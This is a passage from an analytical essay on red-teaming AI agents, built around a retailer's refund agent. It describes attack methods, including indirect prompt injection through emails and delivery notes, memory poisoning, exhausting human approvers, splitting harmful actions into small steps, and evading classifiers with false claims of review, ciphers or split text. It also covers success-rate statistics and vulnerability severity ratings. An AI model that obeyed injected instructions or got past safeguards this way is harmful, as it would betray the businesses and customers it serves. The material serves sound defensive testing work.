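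The deepest access covers the model's internals or the details of its safeguards, which the retailer's testers will have to do without.

I think the retailer should show its testers everything it can, because attackers may learn much of it anyway. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that many of its red team's most damaging attacks depended on details of the system's design, which testers often got just by asking the agent. But an attack built on inside knowledge may exaggerate what an outsider could do. The team can check this by repeating the attack from an ordinary customer's account, using only what a customer could find out.

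### Why testing the bare model is not enough

The retailer could save effort by sending hostile emails straight to the provider's model and reading the replies, but this would not test the order tool. Suppose an email asks where order 5512 is, and the order belongs to someone other than the sender. In the full system, the model reasonably responds by requesting the order from the order tool, and it may have no information about who placed it. The tool should check that the sender's email address matches the owner's. If it doesn't, it will return the owner's name and address, and the agent will include them in its reply to the sender.

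A test of the bare model would miss this flaw because the order tool isn't there. At most, the tester would see a harmless-looking request to look up an order. Testing the bare model can also make the system look less safe than it is. For example, the model might agree to a £5,000 refund that the refund tool would reject.

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, red teams test language models for harmful text and agents for harmful actions, which an agent may take even when its reply is polite.

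OWASP AI Exchange therefore recommends testing the checks on tools separately, by sending requests to the tools directly rather than through the model. At the retailer, a tester would request another customer's order from the order tool. The tester would also send the refund tool a negative amount, an amount in the wrong currency and two simultaneous refund requests. If the model can trigger any of these requests, an attacker only needs to find a prompt that makes it do so.

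Testing the parts of a system separately is not enough, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, showed in July 2025. CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two flaws in the software. Its team first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The team then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. According to OpenAI, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A conventional penetration tester might have reported the flaws as harmless, and a tester who looked only at the model would not have found them.

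### Manual and automated attacks

Because people are better at choosing what to attack and inventing new methods, and software is better at trying many variations, a team can start by hand, pick out the attempts that came closest to succeeding and have a program change their wording, format or language. OWASP AI Exchange also advises testing single messages and long conversations separately, since an attack that fails in one message may succeed over several.

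Some evidence suggests that automation raises the success rate. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a study of 1,674 people who attacked 30 language-model challenges, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. I wouldn't put much weight on the gap, because the people who automated their attacks may also have been more skilled. The challenges also came with a definition of success, which the retailer's team has to work out for itself.

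Open-source programs such as promptfoo, Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's garak send prepared attacks to a model, vary them and score the results. OWASP AI Exchange reviewed five such tools for generative AI and credited only promptfoo with covering indirect prompt injection, the retailer's main worry. The review dates from 2024, so a team should check what the current versions can do.

Sources differ on how well PyRIT suits agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that testers can use it to score tool calls instead of text. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* finds that it does not run tools itself or check whether a system enforces its limits. Both can be true, because the retailer could connect PyRIT to its agent and score the log of tool calls but would still have to test the refund tool's own checks by other means. Inspect, a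 tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, comes closer to what the retailer needs because it runs the agent and its tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment.

Engineers can also attack a product while they are building it. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) presents RAMPART, a framework built on PyRIT that lets developers write attacks in the same form as their software tests. Microsoft sees PyRIT itself as the tool for security researchers who examine the finished system.

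### Judging success

Testers can detect a harm most reliably by looking where it would occur. An agent can write "I have refunded your order" without paying anything, or say it has refused a refund that it actually paid, so the retailer's testers should check the payment record before they read the reply. To test for leaks of personal data, they can invent a customer with an unusual address and search everything the agent sends for that address.

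Automatic checks produce false alarms and miss real leaks. One example in OWASP AI Exchange checks for a leaked phone number by flagging any series of digits. At a retailer, it would also flag every price, date and order number. A search for the invented customer's exact address would miss a reply that gave only the street.

Deciding whether an attack succeeded sometimes takes judgement, and teams often give that job to a second AI model. If this judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless responses as successful attacks, it will report about six successes in 300 attempts that all failed. People should therefore label a sample of the results without seeing the judge's verdicts, then compare their labels with the judge's. The sample has to include attempts that the judge marked as failures, because rechecking only the reported successes would remove false alarms but not reveal the attacks the judge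 missed.

The team also needs to send legitimate refund requests, because an agent that refused every refund would block every refund attack but be unusable for the retailer.

### Lessons from Microsoft's red team

Microsoft's AI red team had tested more than 100 generative AI products by early 2025. The team concluded that testers should start from what a product can do and where people will use it. It seldom needed the attacks common in research papers, which use a model's weights to search for hostile inputs, because simpler methods such as careful wording often worked. Automation helped the team test more widely, but judging some results still required people who understood the subject or the culture. The team also found conventional software flaws, such as an outdated library, in the products around the models.

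The team has since spent a year testing agents already in use, and it got past human approval more consistently than any other control. Many agents must ask a person before they do anything risky. Sometimes the testers triggered so many approval requests that people stopped reading them. In some systems the agent chose when to ask, and the testers influenced that choice. They also broke a harmful action into small steps, none of which seemed to need review. Several attacks required no human action after the user had started the agent.

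Microsoft also found indirect prompt injection to be the most reliable entry point. Testers often used it to plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory, where one successful injection could affect later sessions. If the retailer's agent keeps notes about customers, the team should check whether a hostile email can influence a refund days later.

Microsoft doesn't say how many attempts these findings are based on and describes their frequency only as "high" or "very high". The ranking may be different for other companies' agents. The finding about approval is still believable, because it depends on tired people approving requests. Microsoft recommends that ordinary code decide when an agent must ask for approval, and that the approval screen describe the actual tool call instead of the agent's account of it.

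The year of testing also led Microsoft to add seven categories to its list of ways agents fail. One covers text hidden in images or web pages that an agent sees on a screen. A team still using the 2025 list as its threat model would have no category for such text.

### A test plan for the support agent

Suppose the retailer's agent can pay refunds of up to £100 per order by itself and sends larger ones to staff for approval. A one-page plan, with illustrative numbers, might look like this:

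| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Attackers | A customer with a genuine order; a stranger who knows someone else's order number |
| Target | A copy of the agent with the production model, system prompt, filters, tools and permissions |
| Test data | 200 invented customers and a payment service that pays nothing |
| Access | System prompt, code, tool permissions and logs |
| Out of bounds | The model provider's servers, the real payment company and real customers |
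| Stop if | A real customer's details appear, real money moves or traffic leaves the test network |
| Honest use | 100 ordinary emails, of which the agent should handle at least 95 correctly |
| Judge | Payment records and a search for planted details; two people label a sample of 100 results |
| Deliverables | A success rate for each goal, steps to reproduce each finding, the full logs and a list of what the team did not test |

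| Attacker's goal | Success criterion | Attempts | Expected output if the controls work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain a refund that nobody owes | The payment record shows a refund on an order that the written policy excludes | 30 hostile emails or delivery notes, 10 times each | No payment, and a refusal or a referral to staff |
| Read another customer's order | A planted detail reaches the wrong person, or the order tool releases it | 20 hostile emails, 10 times each; 40 requests straight to the tool | The tool returns nothing, and the reply contains no planted detail |
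| Exceed the refund limit | Refunds on one order pass £100 without approval, or staff approve a large refund that the policy excludes | 15 email conversations, 10 times each; 40 requests straight to the tool; 20 approval requests mixed with 180 honest ones | The tool blocks the excess, and staff reject all 20 requests |

The team plans 650 attempts through the model: 300 for the first goal, 200 for the second and 150 for the third. It runs each email or conversation ten times because the model's responses vary. Most requests that go straight to a tool need to run only once, but the team should repeat simultaneous refund requests because the result can depend on timing.

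The 20 hostile approval requests test people as well as software. The staff should know that an exercise will take place that month, but not which requests belong to it. The 180 honest requests keep the hostile ones from standing out and make the exercise long enough for staff to get bored.

The retailer should set its tolerances before the first attempt. I would accept no leaks of customer data, because a leak can't be undone, and no failures in requests sent directly to the tools. The retailer might tolerate a few wrongful refunds in 300 attempts if the refund limit is low and staff review payments daily. Even if none of the 300 attempts succeeded, the true success rate could still be up to about 1%.

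Before the exercise begins, the team should confirm that the controls work in normal conditions. If the refund limit is switched off in the test copy by mistake, the exercise will produce many findings that apply only to the test copy and not to the live system.

### Reporting and retesting

OWASP AI Exchange asks for the steps that reproduce each finding and their success rate. In the retailer's report, an entry that engineers can act on might read: "A hostile delivery note obtained an excluded refund in 7 of 10 attempts. The filter checks emails but not delivery notes." The report should also name the threats the team did not test, which OWASP AI Exchange counts as findings.

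In a further step of OWASP's manual, as NeuralTrust describes it, the team supplies a way to detect each successful attack and adds the attack to the company's automatic tests. The retest should include variations on the original attack, since a filter that blocks one delivery note may let through the same request in different words. It should also repeat the honest emails, in case the repair made the agent refuse genuine customers.

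*Cloud Security Alliance Offers Playbook for Red Teaming Agentic AI Systems* (Waters, 2025) reports that the Alliance also urges companies to make red teaming part of development. The retailer could run the automated part of its plan whenever it changes the agent and save the approval exercise for larger changes, since the exercise takes staff away from other work.

### What deeper access let government testers find

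The UK's AI Security Institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, looking for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some restrictions removed, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations for misuse. The testers could also switch off individual protections to examine the others. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards after each round, and the testers attacked again.

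UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, and others led it to change how it enforced its policies or to further train its classifiers, the models that label content as harmful or harmless. Testing the whole product also let UK AISI find configurations in which harmful inputs or outputs did not trigger moderation, a problem that better classifiers would not have fixed because the material never reached them.

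Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on its Constitutional Classifiers, which try to detect and block jailbreaks. Anthropic supplied versions of its models that ranged from unprotected to fully protected, so the testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to one defence at a time. They also saw the classifiers' scores, so they could tell whether their last change had brought an attack closer to getting through. An outside attacker learns only whether the attempt succeeded.

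The government teams found that they could bypass the early classifiers completely by including some false statements in a prompt, such as a claim that a human had already reviewed the content. They also got through by using ciphers and by splitting harmful text into innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic patched or improved its defences against these methods. For one universal jailbreak, it restructured the safeguards because a patch would have stopped that attack but not similar ones.

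These accounts come mainly from the companies under test, which also chose what to publish. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI)'s *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that non-public tools and safeguard details helped its evaluations, but it does not list the flaws. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the flaws would have been much harder for outsiders to find. It also reports UK AISI's view that, by the end of testing, finding a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. A real attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing, but only if OpenAI acted on the warnings, and an attacker with many accounts might last longer.

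### Choosing who does the testing

| Testers | Access | Independence | Cost | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Code, logs and colleagues, at any time | Low | Salaries all year, but little extra for each test | Deep knowledge of one product, with the company's own blind spots |
| Hired firm | Whatever the contract allows | Moderate, since the client pays and sets the scope | A fee for each exercise | Experience from other clients, within the days bought |
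| Government team | Potentially very deep, by agreement | High, though it may depend on the developer's cooperation | Public money and much of the developer's staff time | Serious misuse and national security, at a few large developers |
| Public competition | Usually that of an outside user | High for the entrants, though the organiser sets the tasks | Prizes, a safe copy of the system and people to check entries | Many people and methods, on the chosen tasks only |

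Anthropic found that public programmes brought in many varied reports, while specialist teams found subtle flaws that took deep technical knowledge to find. This fits the table, although Anthropic compared government testers with standing bug bounties rather than one-off competitions.

A government team is unlikely to test a retailer's refund agent, so I think the retailer needs both its own staff and a hired firm to do it. The retailer's engineers know that delivery notes reach the model, and they are there on the day the model changes. But they also wrote the refund tool, and people are poor at attacking their own assumptions. A hired firm brings a fresh view and meets the Cloud Security Alliance's requirement for independent penetration tests.

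Firms differ in what they sell, and OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* project has published criteria for choosing between them. Some firms also match their findings to security frameworks. Gautam's *Advancing AI Red Teaming* describes how HackerOne does this and notes that it does not certify compliance. Before signing, the retailer should ask whether the firm will test the tools directly or only send prompts to the model, who checks the automated judge, and whether the retailer will receive the complete logs. A firm that offers only a score and a list of prompts has probably tested the provider's model, so the retailer would still not know whether its order tool gives out other customers' addresses.

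## How much does a red-team result tell us about security?

Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. The rate depends on both the system and how the team runs and counts its attempts. Suppose a hostile email has a 2% chance of getting an undeserved refund from the retailer's agent each time it is sent. A firm that sends every email once will report a rate of about 2%. A firm that sends every email ten times, and counts an email as successful if any attempt works, will report about 18%. A retailer that switched from the first firm to the second might wrongly think its agent had become much less safe.

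### What goes into the number

Teams that report an attack success rate have to choose what to divide the number of successes by. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition held by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Participants could try an attack, watch how the agent responded, and then decide whether to submit it for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions, and 8,648 attacks succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The paper divides by attempts, which is reasonable, though a working attack that nobody submitted would count as a failure.

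The number of tries at each goal can matter even more. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one on the same model. The older method got one response to each harmful request, while the new method got 392 and was counted as successful if the most promising of them was harmful. With 392 tries, an attack that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once on 98% of requests, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

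They also put 160 supposedly harmful requests to an older Llama model without any jailbreak. They asked each one 50 times, with the randomness of the model's responses turned up, and got at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% with about 50 tries. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different judges, but much of the success credited to clever attacks may have come from repeated tries.

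The attack set can also inflate a rate. One of those 160 requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which hardly anyone would call harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, of ten requests about political activities, complying with only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Sets also vary widely in size and subject. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) uses 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, so a percentage from that set and one from the set of 160 measure different things.

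A judge's mistakes can make equally secure systems look different. On average, the reported attack success rate equals the true success rate times the share of successes the judge recognises, plus the true failure rate times the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose half of all attacks succeed on each of two systems. If the judge recognises 90% of successes and miscounts 30% of failures on the first system, the reported rate will average 60% (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3). If it recognises 76% of successes and miscounts 16% of failures on the second, the reported rate will average 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, so its overall accuracy doesn't reveal the difference in its errors.

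A red-team result also depends on the models' settings and on who attacks them. Gray Swan ran most of the models in its competition with step-by-step reasoning switched off, to be fair to models that lack it, so the results may not apply to the products customers use. A few skilled participants also had a disproportionate influence on the results, and every model would have looked safer without them.

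### What a clean run of tests proves

If each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability *p*, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A team that saw no successes can use the same formula to work out how large *p* might still be. Suppose 300 attempts all failed. That result would be almost impossible if *p* were 5%, but likely if *p* were 0.1%. Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the value of *p* that would produce no successes only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this bound.

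If an attacker's chance of success on each attempt is at the upper bound of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The table gives the same calculation for other clean runs.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on *p* | Chance that an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds, if *p* is at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
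| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

The true rate may be far below the bound, and a clean run can't show how far. The attacker can also make more than 100 attempts, since emails cost almost nothing to send.

The retailer's position is worse than the table suggests because its 300 attempts at a wrongful refund are not independent. The team sent 30 different emails or delivery notes ten times each. If the agent treats a given message the same way nearly every time, the repeats add little information, and the team has effectively made only 30 attempts. The upper bound on the share of such messages that would produce a wrongful refund is then nearly 10%.

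An average success rate also doesn't show how the successes are spread across emails. A rate of 1% could mean that every email works one time in a hundred, or that one email in a hundred works every time. An attacker who doesn't know which emails work has the same chance on the first attempt either way. But in the second case, an attacker who finds an email that works can keep using it to collect refunds until somebody notices.

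In experiments on Llama models, Chouldechova and colleagues increased the randomness of the responses. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose because fewer requests had almost no chance of working.

A more basic limit is that the 1% bound applies only to attacks like the ones the team sampled, because the formula assumes attackers draw from the same pool of attacks as the testers. If the retailer's team wrote all 30 messages in English, a clean result gives no bound on the success rate of messages in Welsh, or of instructions hidden in a photograph of a broken kettle. Sending the English messages another 3,000 times wouldn't help. Attackers also learn from refusals, so their fiftieth attempt may have a much better chance than their first.

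### When the attacker adapts

The best evidence on this point comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed set of known attacks or automated attacks not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used methods that revised each attack according to how the system responded, and they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

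Two of the defences tried to keep the model focused on the user's request, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the outside material. A fixed set of attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. The adaptive attacks also got past Google's Model Armor filter more than 90% of the time. The most resistant of the four filters tested let 71% of them through.

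Attackers often succeeded without knowing how a defence worked, though knowing helped. The MELON defence runs the model a second time on a dummy task and compares its actions across the two runs. It relies on the attacker not knowing about the dummy task. An automated search beat MELON 76% of the time with no information about it, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of its design.

Unlike a refund fraudster, these attackers had plenty of computing power and, when they attacked filters, could see the filter's confidence score as well as its verdict. They set out to learn whether each defence could be broken, not how hard that would be. The rates are also hard to compare because Nasr and colleagues used different tests for different defences. Still, a defence that fails this badly against a determined attacker can't have been as strong as a rate near zero implied.

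All 12 defences relied on prompts, extra training, filters or hidden checks on the model's behaviour. None was a fixed limit in ordinary code, such as the retailer's cap on refunds. The results are a good reason not to trust a filter to stop every hostile email, but they don't show that an email can make the refund tool pay more than £100.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected subset of the tests, the humans collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. By contrast, the study of language-model challenges in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* found that automated approaches outperformed manual ones. The results don't really conflict, because Nasr and colleagues compared one program with the combined results of many people. A retailer that can afford only two testers shouldn't expect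 them to match 500 people.

### What the competitions found

Competitions let many people adapt their attacks at the same time. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute, describes one that ran for a month in spring 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, such as shopping and healthcare. They did not know which model they were attacking or who had made it. Automated judges scored the attacks, and participants could appeal to human experts.

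The participants made about 1.8 million attempts and got agents to break their rules more than 62,000 times. Every model failed in every kind of task. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, against 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, which include wrongful refunds, at 36.8% against 4.2%. These rates count whole sessions, which may explain why they are higher than the 3.4% of individual attempts that succeeded.

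The organisers then picked 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With one attack per task, 20% to 60% of tasks ended in a violation, depending on the model. With ten attacks per task, the rate was close to 100% for most models. Because the organisers chose attacks that had already worked, these figures describe an attacker with a collection of proven methods rather than a beginner. Such an attacker is realistic, since people share methods, and attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too. An attack developed against another company's agent could therefore work against the retailer's.

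Dziemian and colleagues' later competition, which had the same institute among its partners, found much lower success rates. Its 464 participants used only indirect injection to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios. Rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which newer models have since replaced.

The fall from 27.1% is not evidence of progress, because the later competition calculated the success rate per attempt rather than per session, gave attackers a single turn, and in nearly every scenario required them to hide the attack from the user as well as carry it out. In those scenarios, an agent that paid a wrongful refund and then mentioned it in its reply would have passed, even though the retailer would still have lost the money.

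A success rate of 0.5% can still leave a system exposed to repeated attacks. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 1,000. The least robust model's rate was 17 times that of the most robust. That difference would matter if the retailer closed an attacker's account after a dozen suspicious emails, but an attacker with unlimited accounts and time would almost certainly succeed against both models.

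Successes in this competition grew roughly in proportion to attempts. Participants did not run out of working attacks, as they might have if each model had only a few weak spots. Their success rate didn't rise either, which is a little surprising if attackers learn as they go. But new scenarios arrived in waves, and participants of different skill came and went, so we can't tell from the totals whether individuals improved.

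Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually have to guess at both. But attackers more skilled or persistent than the 464 participants could exceed that bound.

Rounds of this competition continued until at least August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Gray Swan has also opened a three-week bug bounty for indirect injection against the agent software that companies run. Its results should be closer to the retailer's situation than results from simulated conversations, because real products include tool permissions and other controls around the model.

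### Measuring effort instead

If skilled testers can break every system, the effort they need becomes more informative than whether they succeed. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government published in December 2025, measures this effort in experts' working time. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. In one test, an expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. In another test, finding one in a model released six months later took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

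The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, cited the time needed as evidence of "huge strides". The improvement in those safeguards is probably real, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence of a trend. The expert used a publicly known weakness in the ten-minute test, while the longer test required a new attack. If the developer of the earlier model had patched that weakness the day before, the ten-minute test might also have taken hours. The result also concerns biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. The institute found that jailbreaks for other subjects were often much easier to find, even on the same model.

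More capable models were not reliably harder to break. The institute compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attacks from the 2025 agent competition. Differences in score accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes most of the difference to how much work developers do on their defences, so a retailer can't assume that paying for a more capable model will get it a safer agent.

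*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, measures effort in dollars. The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into complete attacks. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The team tested them on 360 harmful requests about weapons and cyberattacks, and called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five subject areas.

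| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert choices | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The tester's skill made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of random combinations of the same techniques. The expert hadn't tailored the attacks to a particular model. A company that ran only the random search on its product could have reported a jailbreak rate that was too low by a factor of 12.

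Differences between model versions were less predictable. For biological requests, ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four subject areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

The gap between the two pairs of models is too large for judging errors to explain, but the exact counts are less certain. People who checked a sample of the automated judge's decisions found that it missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those error rates applied evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 80% of requests would score only about 62%, below the 75% threshold. The true number of universal jailbreaks is therefore probably higher than the table shows.

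Results with no successes need the most careful interpretation. If none of 1,000 random combinations succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.3%, by the same calculation as before. But the 67 techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so even if the judge made no mistakes, about 300,000 combinations could still be working jailbreaks.

Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because these were too expensive to run at this scale. They point out that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, so the omission matters most for the two models with zeros. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, somebody has found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

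FAR.AI was mostly careful not to overstate its results. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the ranking as "a floor, not a clean bill of health" and explains that the dollar figures apply to attackers who use FAR.AI's own tools. But its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), stated that the two strongest models "did not fail once". The study doesn't establish that, because it tested for universal jailbreaks, and a jailbreak that worked on half the requests would not have counted as one.

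Measures of effort are still more useful than a pass or fail, because they help a company judge which attackers it can deter. A draft rating scale from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes how easy a jailbreak is to discover, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The retailer can compare the effort an attack takes with the money it could bring in. Seven hours of expert work would not be worthwhile for a single £100 refund, but it would be if the attack worked on every order until the end of the month.

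### Is red teaming security theatre?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argued early on that AI red teaming was in danger of becoming security theatre, a display of protection that does little to protect anyone. They reviewed exercises in the AI industry and the research literature, and concluded that it was unclear what the term covered or what part the practice could play in regulation. They accepted that companies could use red teaming effectively in private, but objected to people presenting it as a remedy for every risk from AI.

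A later critique, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), accepts red teaming as a small part of the solution but says testers focus too narrowly on technical flaws in models. Microsoft's red team had already tried to answer some of the sceptics in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). It described its job as imitating real attacks on whole products, which standard tests of a model can't do.

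Defenders of red teaming usually say that its purpose is to find flaws, not to certify that there are none. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise note that many exercises serve as an "existence proof" that a system can misbehave and do not try to measure how often it does. To these defenders, a critic who complains that a clean result proves little has misunderstood the purpose of the test.

The record supports this defence as far as finding flaws goes. The government tests of ChatGPT Agent and of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards all led to repairs, which would not have happened if the tests had been only for show.

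But companies also use red-team results as evidence of security. The developers of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had cited low attack success rates to show that the defences worked. A retailer that chose a filter on that basis would have greatly overestimated its protection. A company that advertises a 1% attack success rate as a sign of security can't then say, when somebody breaks the product, that red teaming was only meant to find flaws.

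A red-team result that only shows an attack exists has little value when everyone already expects one. The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so a developer learns almost nothing from hearing that its model has one too. The more useful details are how the attack got past the safeguards, how long it took to find, and whether an obvious repair would stop it.

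Whether a red-team exercise is theatre depends mainly on what the company does with the results. One way to tell is to ask the retailer's managers, before the test, what result would make them delay the launch. If no result would, the exercise is theatre, however good the testers are.

### What a report has to disclose

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who wants to compare success rates first define what they are measuring, check that the rates measure the same thing, make sure that the requests in the test are really harmful, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method. An adaptive test needs some further details about the testers. For the retailer's refund test, with invented results, the disclosure might look like this:

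| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Success rule | The payment record shows a refund on an order that the written policy excludes |
| Attack set | 30 emails and delivery notes, 20 written for this agent and 10 adapted from public collections, all in English |
| Attempts and counting | 10 attempts per message; 9 of 300 attempts succeeded, using 2 of the 30 messages |
| Judge | Payment records, with no AI judge |
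| System | Model version, system prompt, filters, tool permissions, settings and dates of the test |
| Testers | Two people for five days, with access to the code and logs |
| Adaptation | Testers rewrote messages after each refusal and stopped when time ran out |
| Honest use | The agent handled 97 of 100 ordinary emails correctly |

The entry on attempts is much more useful than the 3% average it would give. Suppose one message worked eight times out of ten and the other worked once. An attacker with the first message would have a 96% chance of getting a refund within two tries. The retailer needs to deal with that message today, but couldn't have identified it from the average alone.

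Reports can easily omit why the testers stopped, but the reason greatly affects how much a clean result tells the retailer. A clean result is better evidence of security if the testers ran out of ideas after three days than if they still had promising attacks to try when the contract ended. When testers rewrite attacks, the report should also count the failed drafts. If they make 40 drafts and report only the final version, which works half the time, the retailer can see how dangerous the finished attack is but not how hard it was to find.

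A public report that included the working attacks would help criminals. Gray Swan found a reasonable compromise for its later competition. It published the test environment so others could run their own attacks under the same conditions, gave each AI company the attacks on its own models, and gave two government institutes everything. It also published 95 attacks on an open model, all of which had failed against the closed models in the competition.

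## What counts as a vulnerability in an AI system, and how is its severity rated?

When the retailer's red team reports the failures it found, someone has to decide which are vulnerabilities. These failures fall into three groups.

| Group | Example at the retailer | Who treats it as a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software flaw in an AI product | The order tool releases any order without checking who asked | Practically everyone |
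| Behaviour that crosses a security boundary | A hostile email makes the agent pay a refund or send out another customer's address | Most organisations, though they disagree about which component is at fault |
| Behaviour that breaks a content rule | A customer talks the agent into writing insults or weapon instructions | Disputed |

An agent that follows instructions it should have ignored might leak an address or write insults. Security teams treat the leak as a security problem, as they would in an ordinary program, because someone obtained data they had no right to. The insults break a rule about what the model may write, but they don't give anyone access to anything.

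Whether a flaw is labelled a vulnerability affects which team receives the report, whether the flaw gets a public record and how quickly anyone has to fix it. The label will also matter legally from December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act's rule against known exploitable vulnerabilities takes effect.

### Microsoft's severity table

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) extended the company's "bug bar", the scale its security staff use to rate reported flaws, to cover AI. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) had written an earlier supplement for machine learning. The newer table rates a prompt injection by what it achieves:

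| Result of the injection | Microsoft's rating |
|---|---|
| The attacker takes another user's data, or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user clicking anything | Critical |
| The same, but the user has to click something | Important |
| The attacker only influences what the model writes | A content issue, which Microsoft assesses separately under its responsible AI principles |

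The same technique can therefore be a critical vulnerability in one product and not a security vulnerability in another. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that let an email extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, belongs in the top row. Microsoft similarly rates poisoning a model as Critical if the model makes decisions about other people, but Low if only the attacker sees its output. It rates copying a confidential model through its answers as Critical and copying a public one as Low. It treats persuading a model to reveal its system prompt as out of scope.

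The table's wording doesn't quite cover the retailer's refund. The attacker writes from their own account and requests the money for themselves, so, read literally, the agent does nothing "on behalf of another user". That phrase suits an assistant that works for one person whose data the attacker wants, but a shop's agent works for the shop and takes email from everybody. A sensible engineer would still rate the refund Critical, because the agent made a payment that the customer had no authority to make. If the retailer borrowed the table, it should change "on behalf of another user" to "with authority the sender lacks".

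### OpenAI's policy on CVEs

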